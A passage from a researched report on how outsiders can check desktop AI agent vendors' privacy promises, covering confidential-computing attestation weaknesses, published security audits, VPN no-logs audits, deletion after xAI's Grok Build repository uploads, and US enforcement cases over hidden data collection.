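Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the chip but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that this lets an attacker divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised one running the same software, without the client noticing. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden discovered the attack, and the affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

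Several proposals would add evidence of a machine's location or ownership to attestation. If the client then accepts only machines in guarded data centres, an attacker can no longer use a key taken from a server in an office.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) combines the processor's usual statement with one from a second, independent root of trust, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security component that records what software a computer has started and has a certificate from the cloud provider. The client checks that both statements describe the same machine, so an attacker can't combine a processor's statement from one computer with a TPM's from another. The researchers built a version for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't yet record enough about running software for the method to work.

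The design assumes that the cloud provider won't attack its own hardware, because if discovered it would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. This assumption is plausible for a large provider hosting someone else's service, but weaker if the provider is also the agent's vendor or if a court has ordered it to cooperate and keep quiet.

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, needs no TPM. The organisation that manages a server signs a certificate for the identity number of its processor. During attestation, the client compares that number with the one in the processor's evidence. Evidence forged with a stolen key still identifies the chip the key came from, so it fails unless the organisation has certified that chip. The organisation can also revoke a certificate as soon as it sells a server or suspects tampering, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

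The check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware. It also supports AMD and Arm processors, though the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware existed yet. AMD and Intel have similar schemes, but each works only with its maker's processors. AMD's gives registered cloud providers their own signing keys, and Intel's lets any owner endorse their own machines.

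Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access the organisation's own machines. If an insider extracts the key from a listed server, imitation servers using that key will pass as genuine until someone revokes the certificate. If the organisation is the vendor, a TEE Anchor certificate is another claim by the company the user is trying to check.

Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper of that name, jointly maintain a public register of processors and their locations. To add a machine, they may have to inspect it in person or fit a tamper-evident tag, and a majority must approve the entry. Sakurai rightly criticises this as expensive, but it has an advantage over TEE Anchor for checking a vendor, because someone other than the vendor has seen the machine. It still assumes that nobody tampers with the machine after the inspection, even though DDRop takes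 minutes to install.

Apple's arrangement with Google also depends on two roots of trust having no weakness in common. TEE.fail showed that an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU may have a common weakness, since a forged attestation from the processor was enough to misuse the GPU. Google's Titan chip would also hinder an outside attacker, but it would hinder Google less.

### What attestation still provides

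How much these attacks matter depends on whom the user is worried about. The table applies when the client enforces attestation, the server has the latest fixes, and outsiders have reviewed the approved software.

| Adversary | What they can usually reach | What attestation still provides |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | The server's software, over the network | Strong protection, until someone finds the next flaw like Mior |
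| Rogue employee | Either the server's software or the machine itself, seldom both | Strong protection from administrators working remotely; weaker protection from staff who can open the server |
| Hosting company | Both | Protection from careless logging and routine access, but not from deliberate tampering |
| Vendor on rented servers | The approved program, and any server it buys for itself | Evidence of which program is running, if the client also checks the server's location with someone independent |
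| Vendor on its own servers | Everything except the chip maker's keys | Protection from accidents and unannounced software changes, but not from a vendor prepared to forge statements |
| State | Whatever it can compel a company to hand over or do | The same as for the company it compels; possibly nothing if that company is the chip maker |

DDRop and TEE.fail are harder for a rogue employee to carry out than the low prices suggest. Both attacks need physical access to the server and control of its software, and large data centres usually give those jobs to different people. A technician would then need an administrator's help, or vice versa, whereas a company can order both to take part.

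The effort a state needs depends on how many people it wants to watch. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access among the ways an attacker could install DDRop, and a state could fairly easily compel one visit to one server. But in a system like Apple's, which hides whose request is going to which server, the state could not pick the server that will handle a particular person's screenshots. It would have to tamper with many servers or order a software change, which would have to appear in the public log.

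A vendor that breaks its promise on an ordinary server only has to turn on logging, and can later call it a mistake. On an attested server, it has to either publish a program that copies data or have staff open machines and forge signatures. The physical attack costs little, and a user would not detect it from outside, but it would be very hard to explain as an accident, and the staff who carried it out could testify about it.

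## Independent audits and what they certify

Outsiders can learn whether a vendor keeps an agent's screenshots on its servers, or trains on them, only if the vendor gives someone access or the law forces it to. Vendors usually give access through an independent audit. The vendor normally chooses the auditor, pays for the work and decides what to publish, so the audit's terms matter as much as its conclusion.

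### The terms of an audit

Before an audit starts, the vendor and the auditor agree on a scope, which lists the systems and questions the auditor will examine. The scope can be very narrow. For example, NCC Group (2024), a British security company, reviewed encrypted disk storage on Google's cloud using architecture documents but no source code. It also left some details out of the public version at Google's request.

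An auditor who sees only documents learns how a system is meant to work. Source code shows what a program would do if it ran, and inspecting live servers can show whether they are running that program. Interviews with staff can reveal undocumented databases and backups, but the auditor has to accept some of the answers without verifying them.

Large vendors have too many servers to inspect one by one, so auditors take samples. Suppose 30 of a vendor's 3,000 servers secretly keep requests. An auditor who inspects 60 servers at random has about a 54 percent chance of missing all 30, and if the vendor picks the 60, that calculation doesn't apply. Auditors usually do better to examine the system that installs software on all the servers, then check a few servers against it.

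An audit's findings apply to a particular date or period, so a vendor that updates its software every week can soon be running a version the auditor never examined.

### Security reviews, SOC 2, ISO certificates and privacy tests

Companies use the word "audit" for several different exercises. In a security review, specialists search specified software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm gives an opinion on controls that the company has described, such as how it approves access to customer data. The examination always covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months.

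An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a company's system for managing information-security risks meets an international standard. It lasts three years, with shorter checks in between. Some companies also hire auditors to test a specific privacy claim, such as "we keep no logs".

| Exercise | What outsiders can usually read | Could it detect undisclosed collection of screen data? |
|---|---|---|
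| Security review | The report, if the client agrees to publish it | Yes, if the scope includes the client software and what it sends |
| SOC 2 report | Nothing, or a short summary; customers can request the report | Only if one of the company's own controls covers it |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The certificate and its scope, but not the auditor's findings | Very unlikely |
| Test of a specific privacy claim | Anything from a full report to a press release | Yes, if the claim rules out the collection and the auditor examines the client or its traffic |

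A SOC 2 or ISO auditor might notice that a vendor's client software uploads the whole screen, but wouldn't normally be looking for it. The vendor could pass both audits if it stored the images securely and had no written control against collecting them.

Desktop-agent vendors mostly offer SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed these on their websites (the SOC 2 reports were Type 2), and Anthropic also had a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Customers can request the SOC 2 reports, generally under a confidentiality agreement. Before relying on one, they need to check that it covers the agent's client, the servers that process screen data, and privacy as well as security. OpenAI's report covered its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, so it is little help to an individual subscriber who has turned on Computer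 History.

Two far more detailed public reports cover AI features on phones. They are a good guide to what a desktop-agent vendor could publish and what readers would still not know afterward.

### Trail of Bits on WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta hired Trail of Bits, a New York security company, to review Private Processing, the attested system behind WhatsApp's AI features, before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025. They had full access to source code, documentation and deployed machines, and they assumed the attacker might be a Meta insider with physical access. They then spent five more engineer-days checking Meta's fixes.

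| Severity | Fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

Several of the high-severity flaws would have let a tampered server pass every attestation check. The protected virtual machine loaded some settings after the processor had taken its measurement, so an insider could have used them to run extra code. The attestation contained no fresh value from the client, so someone who broke into one server could have replayed its attestation indefinitely. WhatsApp also didn't check which transparency log a release came from, so a Meta engineer could have entered a malicious program in an unmonitored test log and users' phones would have accepted it. Meta fixed all three flaws.

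The two high-severity findings that Meta only partly fixed matter most to outsiders. First, nobody outside Meta can rebuild the server software from public source code. Meta has since moved part of it to open-source components and records the exact versions it uses, but Hess and colleagues conclude that unaffiliated reviewers still can't get full assurance from reading the source. Second, WhatsApp could not tell whether a genuine AMD processor belonged to Meta. Meta now publishes a fingerprint of each processor's certificate in an outside log, which lets outsiders spot a processor already known to be compromised but not check that the others are intact.

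Hess and colleagues found no indication that users' data was available to Meta during processing or that the system kept it afterwards. This is about as close as a published audit of an AI service comes to confirming a promise not to retain data. However, the consultants spent only four weeks with the system, which Meta was still developing. They did not attempt physical attacks or review the relay run by Fastly, the log monitor run by Cloudflare, or the firmware from AMD and NVIDIA.

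An audit's summary can be more favorable than its detailed findings, so both are worth reading. Hess and colleagues describe a flaw that would let an engineer rename files in a package of model weights and prompts without changing its logged hash. Their opening pages list it as resolved, but their detailed results list it as unresolved and give Meta's reasons for leaving it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) begins by saying that Meta patched the vulnerabilities that had compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, and later gives the more mixed count of 16, 4 and 8.

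Meta commissioned a parallel review from NCC Group, which took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider. NCC Group (2025) worked mainly from source code, with some testing in development environments, and cautioned that no such review could be exhaustive. heise online's *Writing Help* notes that both reviews reached much the same conclusion. Users still have to trust that Meta isn't colluding with partners such as Fastly and Cloudflare, and that the unpublished parts of the software contain no back doors. Both reviewers urged Meta to work towards reproducible builds.

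### NCC Group on Google's Private AI Compute

Google hired NCC Group in 2025 to review Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for some phone features. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives the total effort as 100 person-days, including 15 spent preparing the public report. The reviewers made 11 findings: three medium, four low and four informational. The published table lists all 11 as "reported". Google says it is working on them, but unlike the WhatsApp report, this one contains no systematic check of the fixes.

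The review did not cover the phone apps that use the system. The reviewers could therefore assess what happened to a request after it reached Google, but not whether an app had put more in the request than the user expected. If an audit of a desktop agent also left out the app, it could not detect undisclosed collection of screen data. The review also did not cover the platform that runs Google's protected servers on AMD processors.

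Some of the evidence came through Google's own tools. Anderson and colleagues lacked the access to check that crashing programs don't save copies of users' data, so Google shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that no memory dump appeared. The tool Google used did display the programs' error messages, which could contain user data. Google later explained that it automatically removes such data. The reviewers had to accept that explanation, along with Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data.

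The reviewers also did what they call a light-touch review of more than 370 internal services that the system could contact, to see which might receive private information. Some links to descriptions of the services were broken, and others led to several possible matches, so the reviewers picked the most likely one. The contact restrictions guard only against accidents, since a malicious program could ignore them.

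The most important finding is that Google's own systems check Google's servers. In the attestation protocol described earlier, the user's device looks up the server's measurement in a public log. In the version NCC Group reviewed, the phone instead trusts a key built into its software. Google's key store uses the matching private key only for servers approved by Borg Prime, Google's central task management system, which checks their attestations.

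Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has robustly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so." They regard this exception as unavoidable because Google designs the AI chips that must have access to the data. That is a fair point about hardware, but a log that outsiders could check would make a deliberate change harder to hide. At the time of the review, only Google and auditors it admitted could verify the components. Google has said it will open more of the evidence to outside experts.

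Google summarises the result differently, writing that an outside auditor found that its design meets "strict privacy and security guidelines." This isn't false, but it omits the exception the auditor's conclusion makes for Google itself.

### "No-logs" audits of VPN services

Promises not to keep data were a selling point for virtual private network (VPN) companies long before they were for AI companies. A VPN sends a customer's traffic through the company's servers, which could record who connected and which sites they visited. Many providers say they keep no such logs, and some hire auditors to check.

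Deloitte examined NordVPN's claim in late 2022 by interviewing employees and inspecting server configurations, technical logs and several types of server. NordVPN customers can read the full report after logging in. According to *Public Report* (Fernick, 2021), NCC Group spent parts of two quarters examining both the security of Google's VPN and Google's privacy claims about it, and returned for a follow-up in late 2022.

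Police and courts have since put some providers' claims to a harder test:

- In a 2016 bomb-hoax case, an FBI affidavit recorded that Private Internet Access could say only that the addresses in question came from the US east coast. This is strong evidence because it comes from investigators who wanted the logs.
- Turkish investigators seized an ExpressVPN server while looking into the murder of Russia's ambassador in December 2016. ExpressVPN says they found no useful logs.
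- Swedish police arrived at Mullvad's office in April 2023 with a warrant for computers holding customer data. Mullvad, which had already published outside reviews of its servers, says they left empty-handed after staff explained that it had no such data. The police seem to have accepted an explanation, so this is weaker support than a search would have been.

Later evidence contradicted other no-logs claims. IPVanish advertised "zero logs", and in 2016 its owner first told US investigators that it had none, but after a second summons it supplied a suspect's name, address and connection times. PureVPN also advertised no logs, but in 2017 its records helped the FBI link an account to a stalking suspect's home and workplace. Its privacy policy allowed it to record connections, so a tester would have had to define "logs" before checking for them. In 2020, researchers found that UFO VPN, which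 also claimed to keep no logs, had an open database containing plain-text passwords and users' internet addresses.

None of the three appears to have had a published no-logs audit at the time. Their failures are a good reason to distrust unaudited promises, but we can learn little from them about how often auditors miss problems.

VPN audits are also an imperfect precedent for auditing desktop agents. A VPN server can work by forwarding encrypted traffic that it can't read, and some providers run servers without hard disks, so a restart erases everything. An agent's vendor has to decrypt screenshots to process them, and may copy them for safety checks or debugging. An auditor would have to follow the data through the processing, safety and debugging systems.

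### Assessments ordered by the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission can require a company that has misled consumers to undergo outside assessments, often for 20 years. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported every two years. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that a researcher had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The public copy of PwC's report was heavily redacted.

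Megan Gray, a lawyer and Stanford fellow, argued in a 2018 paper that people were wrong to call these assessments audits. The company described its own privacy programme, and the assessor could accept management's statements as evidence that the programme worked. An assessor who only checks that a company follows its own procedures can easily miss that the procedures are inadequate.

The FTC tightened its requirements for Facebook's privacy assessor in a 2019 settlement that also included a $5 billion penalty. The assessor now has to gather facts, take samples and run tests, and, in the FTC's words, "must not rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook management." The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. In May 2023, the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme, which suggests the stricter requirements worked, at least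 for finding problems.

The FTC's order against Zoom followed a 2020 complaint that the company had advertised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. The order requires a security assessment every two years for 20 years, and no finding may rest "solely" on management's assertions. This is weaker than the Facebook order, which bars findings that rest "primarily" on such assertions, because Zoom's assessor could comply by adding a single document to a manager's word. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, one of two who dissented, objected that the settlement dealt with security but neglected privacy.

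For someone checking a desktop agent, an FTC assessment has one clear advantage over a voluntary audit, because a company that misleads the assessor breaks a binding order. But the FTC doesn't routinely publish the reports it receives, so users may learn little more than that an assessment exists.

### Proving that data is gone

A no-logs auditor checks whether a system is set up to keep data. Deletion is harder to confirm because the company had the data and could have copied it anywhere before deleting it.

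After the discovery that Grok Build had uploaded users' repositories, Elon Musk promised on 13 July 2026 to delete everything uploaded so far, writing that "zero anything whatsoever will remain," Axios reported. xAI then acknowledged that it had kept coding data by default during the early test period. According to CyberInsider, the company said it had turned this off for everyone on 12 July and was deleting what it had kept. It did not say how many users were affected, exactly what it had stored or whether it would notify anyone. The Hacker News (2026) adds that xAI had not said how long it kept the repositories. An auditor could not confirm that everything had been deleted without a list of what xAI had stored.

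An auditor would next check the storage itself, because some systems keep old versions of files, and deleting a file may only add a marker that hides it. NetApp's *How to check if an object has delete markers for StorageGRID* shows how to list both the markers and the versions on one such system. xAI used Google's cloud storage, which can also keep old versions and by default keeps deleted files recoverable for seven days. According to Google's documentation, deleted data can take up to six months to expire from its backups, so an auditor who found an empty folder in July would have had good reason to check again in January.

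Copies elsewhere are the bigger problem. The storage names that cereblab recovered included SHA-256 hashes of the uploaded files, so an auditor could search xAI's other systems for files with the same hashes. This would find exact duplicates but miss edited or recompressed copies. The auditor could also ask for records of who had read the files, but Google's cloud doesn't record reads of stored files unless the customer turns that on, so there may be no records for the relevant weeks.

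Even with complete cooperation, the auditor can search only the places they know about. Copying a file leaves no trace in the original, and an engineer may have saved an archive to a laptop while investigating a fault. If xAI had trained a model on the code, deleting the files would not remove what the model had learned. (There is no evidence that it did.)

A company can make deletion easier to verify by encrypting each user's data with a separate key from the start and keeping that key in hardware that never releases it. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including the backups, so an auditor has to confirm that one key was destroyed instead of searching for thousands of files. Copies that someone had already decrypted would survive. xAI has not said whether it stored the repositories this way.

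Quickly deleting the stored archives would also destroy the best evidence of how many people were affected and what xAI took from them. Ideally, an auditor would record both before the deletion, without keeping the archives' contents.

There is little public evidence on whether xAI kept its promise. Noqta's *xAI's Grok Build Caught Silently Uploading Entire Code Repositories to the Cloud* (2026) reports that one user found all 143 of their archives still listed more than a day after opting out. Noqta cites The Hacker News, but that site's article doesn't contain the claim, so the claim warrants caution. The user's finding, like Cantina's earlier check, concerns only the archives' names, not their contents.

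cereblab noted on 14 July that the deletion was "not yet confirmed complete", and three days later Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reported that outsiders had no way to verify it. Neither xAI nor an outside auditor appears to have published a confirmation since. Zhipu at least cited two outside checks after the ZCode uploads.

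## Enforcement cases over hidden data collection

A vendor can refuse an audit more easily than a demand from a regulator or court. Since 2009, US authorities have brought cases against companies whose software collected more data than users had reason to expect. None of the cases below involved a desktop agent, but several involved data that such an agent could collect, including keystrokes, screenshots and the text of secure web pages.

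### What the law requires regulators to show

Most of these cases rest on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. Unfairness doesn't require a false statement, so the FTC can use it against a company that made no promises to consumers.

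The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It usually negotiates an order that restricts what the company may do, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Some companies also agree to pay money in a first settlement.

An FTC complaint is an allegation, not a ruling that the company broke the law, and a company that settles doesn't admit that it did, as the FTC noted when it announced the Sears settlement. Of the cases below, only *Rodriguez v. Google* went to a jury. The facts in the others are the authorities' account, except where a researcher published captures that readers can check.

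### Sears: an accurate description on line 75

Between April 2007 and January 2008, the retailer Sears invited 15% of visitors to its websites to join "My SHC Community". It offered them $10 to install "research software" and keep it for a month. In the invitation email, Sears told them the software would "confidentially track your online browsing".

In its complaint in *In the Matter of Sears Holdings Management Corporation* (2009), the FTC alleged that Sears's software sent nearly all of a computer's internet activity to servers run on Sears's behalf. This included the text of online bank statements, drug prescription records and library borrowing histories, and the sender, recipient and subject of web-based emails.

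Sears had disclosed most of this. The registration page contained a licence agreement in a box that showed ten lines at a time, and an accurate description of the monitoring began at about line 75. Edelman, in *The Sears "Community" Installation of ComScore*, counted 2,971 words in the agreement, over 54 screens. Users had to tick a box confirming that they had read it. The FTC still charged Sears with deception, because the phrase "online browsing" described the monitoring incompletely and the licence did not adequately correct this.

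The Sears case shows a weakness in comparing an agent's traffic only with its full privacy policy, as AudAgent does. Sears's software worked substantially as its licence described, so it would probably have passed such a check. A tester also has to record what the vendor told users before they installed the program.

Benjamin Googins, a researcher at the security company Computer Associates, published the first critique of the Sears tracking software in late December 2007. *Sears IT Practices Called Into Question* (Claburn, 2008) reports that Edelman, who taught at Harvard Business School, followed within days. Edelman filmed the installation and used a packet sniffer, a program that records network traffic, to identify the market research company ComScore as the software's maker. Users could hardly have discovered this themselves, because the email named the supplier as VoiceFive and the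 installer carried the name TMRG. A Sears vice-president replied that the company "goes to great lengths to describe the tracking aspect".

Sears agreed to stop collecting data from the people who had installed the software and to destroy the data it had already collected. If it offered tracking software again, it would have to describe the data clearly before installation, separately from any licence agreement. The FTC (2009) order defined tracking software broadly enough to include programs that transmit data stored or created on the computer. Most desktop agents would fit that definition, although the order binds only Sears.

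In 2018 the FTC narrowed the definition at Sears's request. It no longer covers a program that reports only its own settings, whether it works, and how people use it. This is close to the usual distinction between a program's telemetry and its collection of other data.

### Compete, Upromise and Avast: promises of anonymity

Compete, a Boston market research company, collected browsing data through its own toolbar, a consumer panel, and software that other companies built into their products. By October 2011 it had data from more than 4 million people, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Compete, Inc* (2013). Compete told toolbar users that it would "anonymously" pool the web pages they visited, and its privacy policy promised to remove personally identifiable information before transmission. But the software captured some of what people typed into secure pages, including card numbers,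 passwords and Social Security numbers, and sent it unencrypted.

*The Pathologies of Online Display Advertising Marketplaces* (Edelman, 2010) includes the traffic that showed this. Upromise, a company that helps families save for college, had built Compete's software into its toolbar. Edelman installed the toolbar, went to an online shop and typed a made-up card number into the encrypted checkout page. The toolbar read the number inside the browser and sent it, with the expiry date and security code, to an address registered to Compete. Because the toolbar didn't encrypt this transmission, Edelman could read it without an intercepting proxy.

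The made-up number worked as a canary, but not a perfect one. Genuine card numbers pass a simple arithmetic test, the Luhn check. Starting from the right, one doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a genuine number is a multiple of 10. Edelman's number gives 57, so a filter that blocked only valid card numbers would have let it through. The capture alone therefore couldn't show whether Compete had such a filter. (cereblab's fake access keys for the Grok Build test had the same limitation.)

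The FTC's investigation found that Compete had not used a "simple, commonly used" algorithm for screening out card numbers, presumably the Luhn check. Its filters depended on the names that websites gave their form fields, so one would block a field called "PIN" but not one called "security code". Compete applied some filters only after the data had reached its servers.

In three counts of its complaint, the FTC accused Compete of deceiving consumers about how much data it collected, whether it removed personal data and whether it protected that data. A fourth count alleged unfairness, because consumers had no practical way to avoid the risk. According to the FTC, the settlement required Compete to get express consent before collecting data, delete or anonymise the data it already held, and tell people how to uninstall the software.

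Upromise said that about 1 percent of its 12 million members had used the feature. The FTC brought a separate case against Upromise in 2012, alleging that the toolbar had captured passwords and financial account numbers as well as the sites and links users visited. Upromise settled, but in March 2013 it began distributing a new toolbar called RewardU. The FTC (2017) took Upromise to court, alleging that it had not made the disclosures for RewardU that the first order required. This time Upromise paid a $500,000 penalty.

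The antivirus company Avast advertised its software and browser extensions as protection against online tracking. It also told users that it shared their data only in anonymous, aggregate form. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, Avast collected users' browsing histories through these same products and, between 2014 and 2020, sold them to more than 100 companies through a subsidiary called Jumpshot. The records included a persistent identifier for each browser, so a buyer could follow one person's visits over time.

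In October 2019 Wladimir Palant, the creator of Adblock Plus, published an analysis of the data that Avast's extensions sent. The traffic showed that Avast received detailed browsing histories, but it couldn't show who bought them. In January 2020 the news sites Motherboard and PCMag identified buyers from leaked contracts and other internal documents. Avast closed Jumpshot within days.

The FTC charged Avast with unfairly collecting and selling browsing data and with two kinds of deception. In February 2024, Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. It also had to delete the data it had passed to Jumpshot and any algorithms Jumpshot had built from it. The requirement to delete algorithms would matter to a desktop agent vendor that had trained a model on screenshots. The FTC finalized the order in June 2024.

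### DesignerWare: screenshots and keystrokes on rented computers

The FTC's closest precedent for data collection by a desktop agent concerns a program called PC Rental Agent. DesignerWare, a small Pennsylvania company, licensed it to rent-to-own computer shops, which could use it to disable a computer remotely if the customer stopped paying. The FTC's *In the Matter of DesignerWare, LLC* (2012) puts the number of installations at about 420,000.

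An add-on called Detective Mode could also record keystrokes, take screenshots and photograph whoever was in front of the webcam. Once a shop turned it on, the computer sent the data it collected to DesignerWare's servers every two minutes for an hour, or until the shop told it to stop. The servers forwarded everything to the shop by unencrypted email. The screenshots showed medical records, bank statements and sometimes people discussing their defence in a lawsuit. Some webcam photos showed children, and others showed couples having sex.

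DesignerWare made no privacy promise to the renters and designed Detective Mode to run without their knowledge, so the FTC's main charge was unfairness. The people affected risked having their medical and financial information exposed to strangers. They couldn't avoid this because they couldn't see or uninstall the program. The FTC saw no legitimate benefit, since a shop could disable a missing computer without watching anyone use it. The FTC also charged DesignerWare with giving the shops the means to spy.

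The one count of deception concerned Detective Mode, which could display a fake registration window for Microsoft Windows or another familiar program. The window wouldn't close until the user entered a name, address and phone number. The shop received these details, and no software was registered.

The complaint also quotes an August 2010 email in which one of DesignerWare's owners compared the program to spyware and explained that antivirus programs couldn't detect it. A regulator can compel a company to hand over such an email, but an outside researcher would see it only if someone leaked it.

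The software came to light because of a shop's mistake. In December 2010 a manager in Casper, Wyoming, went to repossess a computer from Brian and Crystal Byrd, wrongly believing they still owed money. According to *Suit against PC renter raises privacy questions* (2011), Brian Byrd showed the manager a receipt, and the manager showed Byrd a photograph of Byrd using the computer. The Byrds sued in May 2011. Courthouse News reports evidence from the case that the shop's operator had accessed their computer 347 times over 11 days. Detective Mode had been available since at least 2007.

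DesignerWare and seven rental companies settled with the FTC in September 2012. According to the FTC, the orders banned them from using such monitoring software, and from tracking a computer's location without the renter's consent and notice to whoever was using it. The orders also barred the rental companies from using improperly gathered information to collect debts. The FTC later approved nine final orders covering the companies and DesignerWare's two principals.

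Someone who installs a desktop agent knows it is there, so the FTC would find it harder to argue that the user could not avoid the collection. The DesignerWare complaint, however, counted harm to people who merely used a rented computer or came within view of its camera. The FTC could perhaps extend that reasoning to people whose messages appear on an agent user's screen, like the MacStories writer's colleague, but it has not tried to do so in court.

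### Google: two settings that users misunderstood

Apple's Safari browser by default blocked most third-party cookies, the small files that advertising networks use to recognise people across websites. Google told Safari users that this setting would keep them out of targeted advertising from its DoubleClick network, so they didn't need to do anything else. But according to the FTC, Google placed an advertising cookie on their computers for several months in 2011 and 2012.

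Google used two exceptions in Safari's cookie rules, which the FTC (2012) explained to businesses. Safari accepted a third-party cookie if the user submitted information through a form on the page, and once it had accepted one cookie from a domain, it accepted others from the same domain. Google's code made Safari act as though the user had submitted a form. Safari then accepted a temporary DoubleClick cookie, after which it could also accept the advertising cookie.

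Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, discovered the method, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in February 2012. An FTC order from October 2011 already barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices, so the FTC could seek a penalty for violating that order. Without admitting liability, Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for a violation of one of its orders. According to the FTC, a federal court approved the settlement on 16 November 2012, rejecting objections from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

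*Rodriguez v. Google* concerned app data that Google collected from users who had switched off a setting called Web & App Activity. Many apps made by other companies contain Google's Firebase analytics code, which continued to send Google data about these users' activity in the apps. The users might have expected switching off the setting to stop this collection. Google argued that the setting controlled only what it saved to a person's account, and that it stored the app data separately under identifiers that did not name anyone.

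Users filed the suit in July 2020. They obtained Google's internal messages through discovery, the process by which parties to a US lawsuit exchange evidence. In January 2025 the judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss the case before trial, citing messages in which employees discussed how vaguely Google described the setting. One worry was that a fuller description "could sound alarming to users".

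In September 2025 a jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and awarded about $425.7 million to a class of roughly 98 million people, or a little over $4 each. The users had asked for more than $31 billion. The jury rejected their claim under a California law on unauthorised computer access, and it awarded no punitive damages because it did not find that Google had acted with malice. In January 2026 Judge Seeborg declined to make Google give up a further $2.36 billion in profits and denied Google's request to break up the class. Google said it would appeal, so the award was not yet final.

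The jury in *Rodriguez* had to decide what an ordinary person would think the switch did. The same question arises with Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting, which xAI could defend as a control over training alone. The verdict suggests that a vendor takes a risk if it relies on a narrow reading that its settings page doesn't explain. But the verdict doesn't bind other courts, and a better-worded setting could lead to a different result.

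### Phones and televisions that record the screen

In February 2019 the news site TechCrunch reported that iPhone apps from companies including Air Canada, Expedia and Hotels.com recorded users' in-app screens. The apps contained "session replay" code from Glassbox, which let the companies play back each tap and swipe. A researcher who writes as The App Analyst had found that Air Canada's app failed to mask some card and passport details in these recordings. The researcher also examined other apps through an intercepting proxy. TechCrunch found no mention of screen recording in the apps' privacy policies.

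The next day, Apple told the developers to remove the code or disclose the recording properly, and threatened to take action against apps that didn't comply. It relied on the App Store's rules, which require explicit consent and a visible sign whenever an app records user activity. Apple moved much faster than any regulator in these cases, but it has less control over Mac programs from outside its store.

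From February 2014, Vizio's televisions sampled pixels on the screen every second and matched them against a database of programmes and films, a technique called automatic content recognition. It worked on anything the television displayed, including DVDs and cable channels. Vizio sold the viewing histories and arranged for other companies to add details such as age, income and education. It also installed the software remotely on older sets people already owned. The relevant setting, "Smart Interactivity", was on by default, and Vizio described it as enabling "program offers and suggestions".

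The journalist Julia Angwin reported the tracking for ProPublica in November 2015, drawing partly on a document that Vizio had filed for investors before a planned share sale. Vizio had promoted the value of its viewing data to investors while telling viewers very little about it. Researchers at Avast intercepted a Vizio television's traffic the same month and described the tracking as a privacy problem. (Avast was selling its own users' browsing histories at the time.)

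The FTC and New Jersey sued Vizio in February 2017, alleging that it tracked viewers unfairly and deceived them about what its "Smart Interactivity" feature did. Vizio settled for $2.2 million. It also had to delete most of the viewing data it had collected before March 2016, get express consent before collecting more, and submit to outside assessments of its privacy programme.

In December 2025 Texas sued five other television makers, Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL, under its own law against deceptive trade practices. The state alleges that their software can capture the screen every 500 milliseconds and that the companies did not obtain meaningful consent. Two days after the suits were filed, a Texas court temporarily barred Hisense from collecting and selling Texans' viewing data. Samsung agreed in February 2026 to stop collecting Texans' viewing data without express consent. The other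 suits were still open then, and no court had ruled on whether the companies had broken the law.

These televisions may also capture a computer's screen. In a 2024 study, Anselmi, Vekaria and colleagues tested Samsung and LG sets in the UK and the US and found that recognition traffic continued when a set served as an external display. The researchers couldn't read the encrypted fingerprints, so they inferred this from the traffic's destination and pattern. The traffic stopped when they opted out. Connecting a laptop to such a television may therefore reveal something about what is on its screen to a company that supplied none of the laptop's software.

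### Who found out, and how long it took

The table leaves out the Texas suits, which are too recent to compare.

| Case | Collection began | Exposed | Source of the decisive evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sears | April 2007 | December 2007 | Outside researchers | Final order, August 2009 |
| Compete | January 2006 | January 2010 | Outside researcher | Final complaint, February 2013 |
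| DesignerWare | 2007 or earlier | December 2010 | A shop manager, by accident | Settlement, September 2012 |
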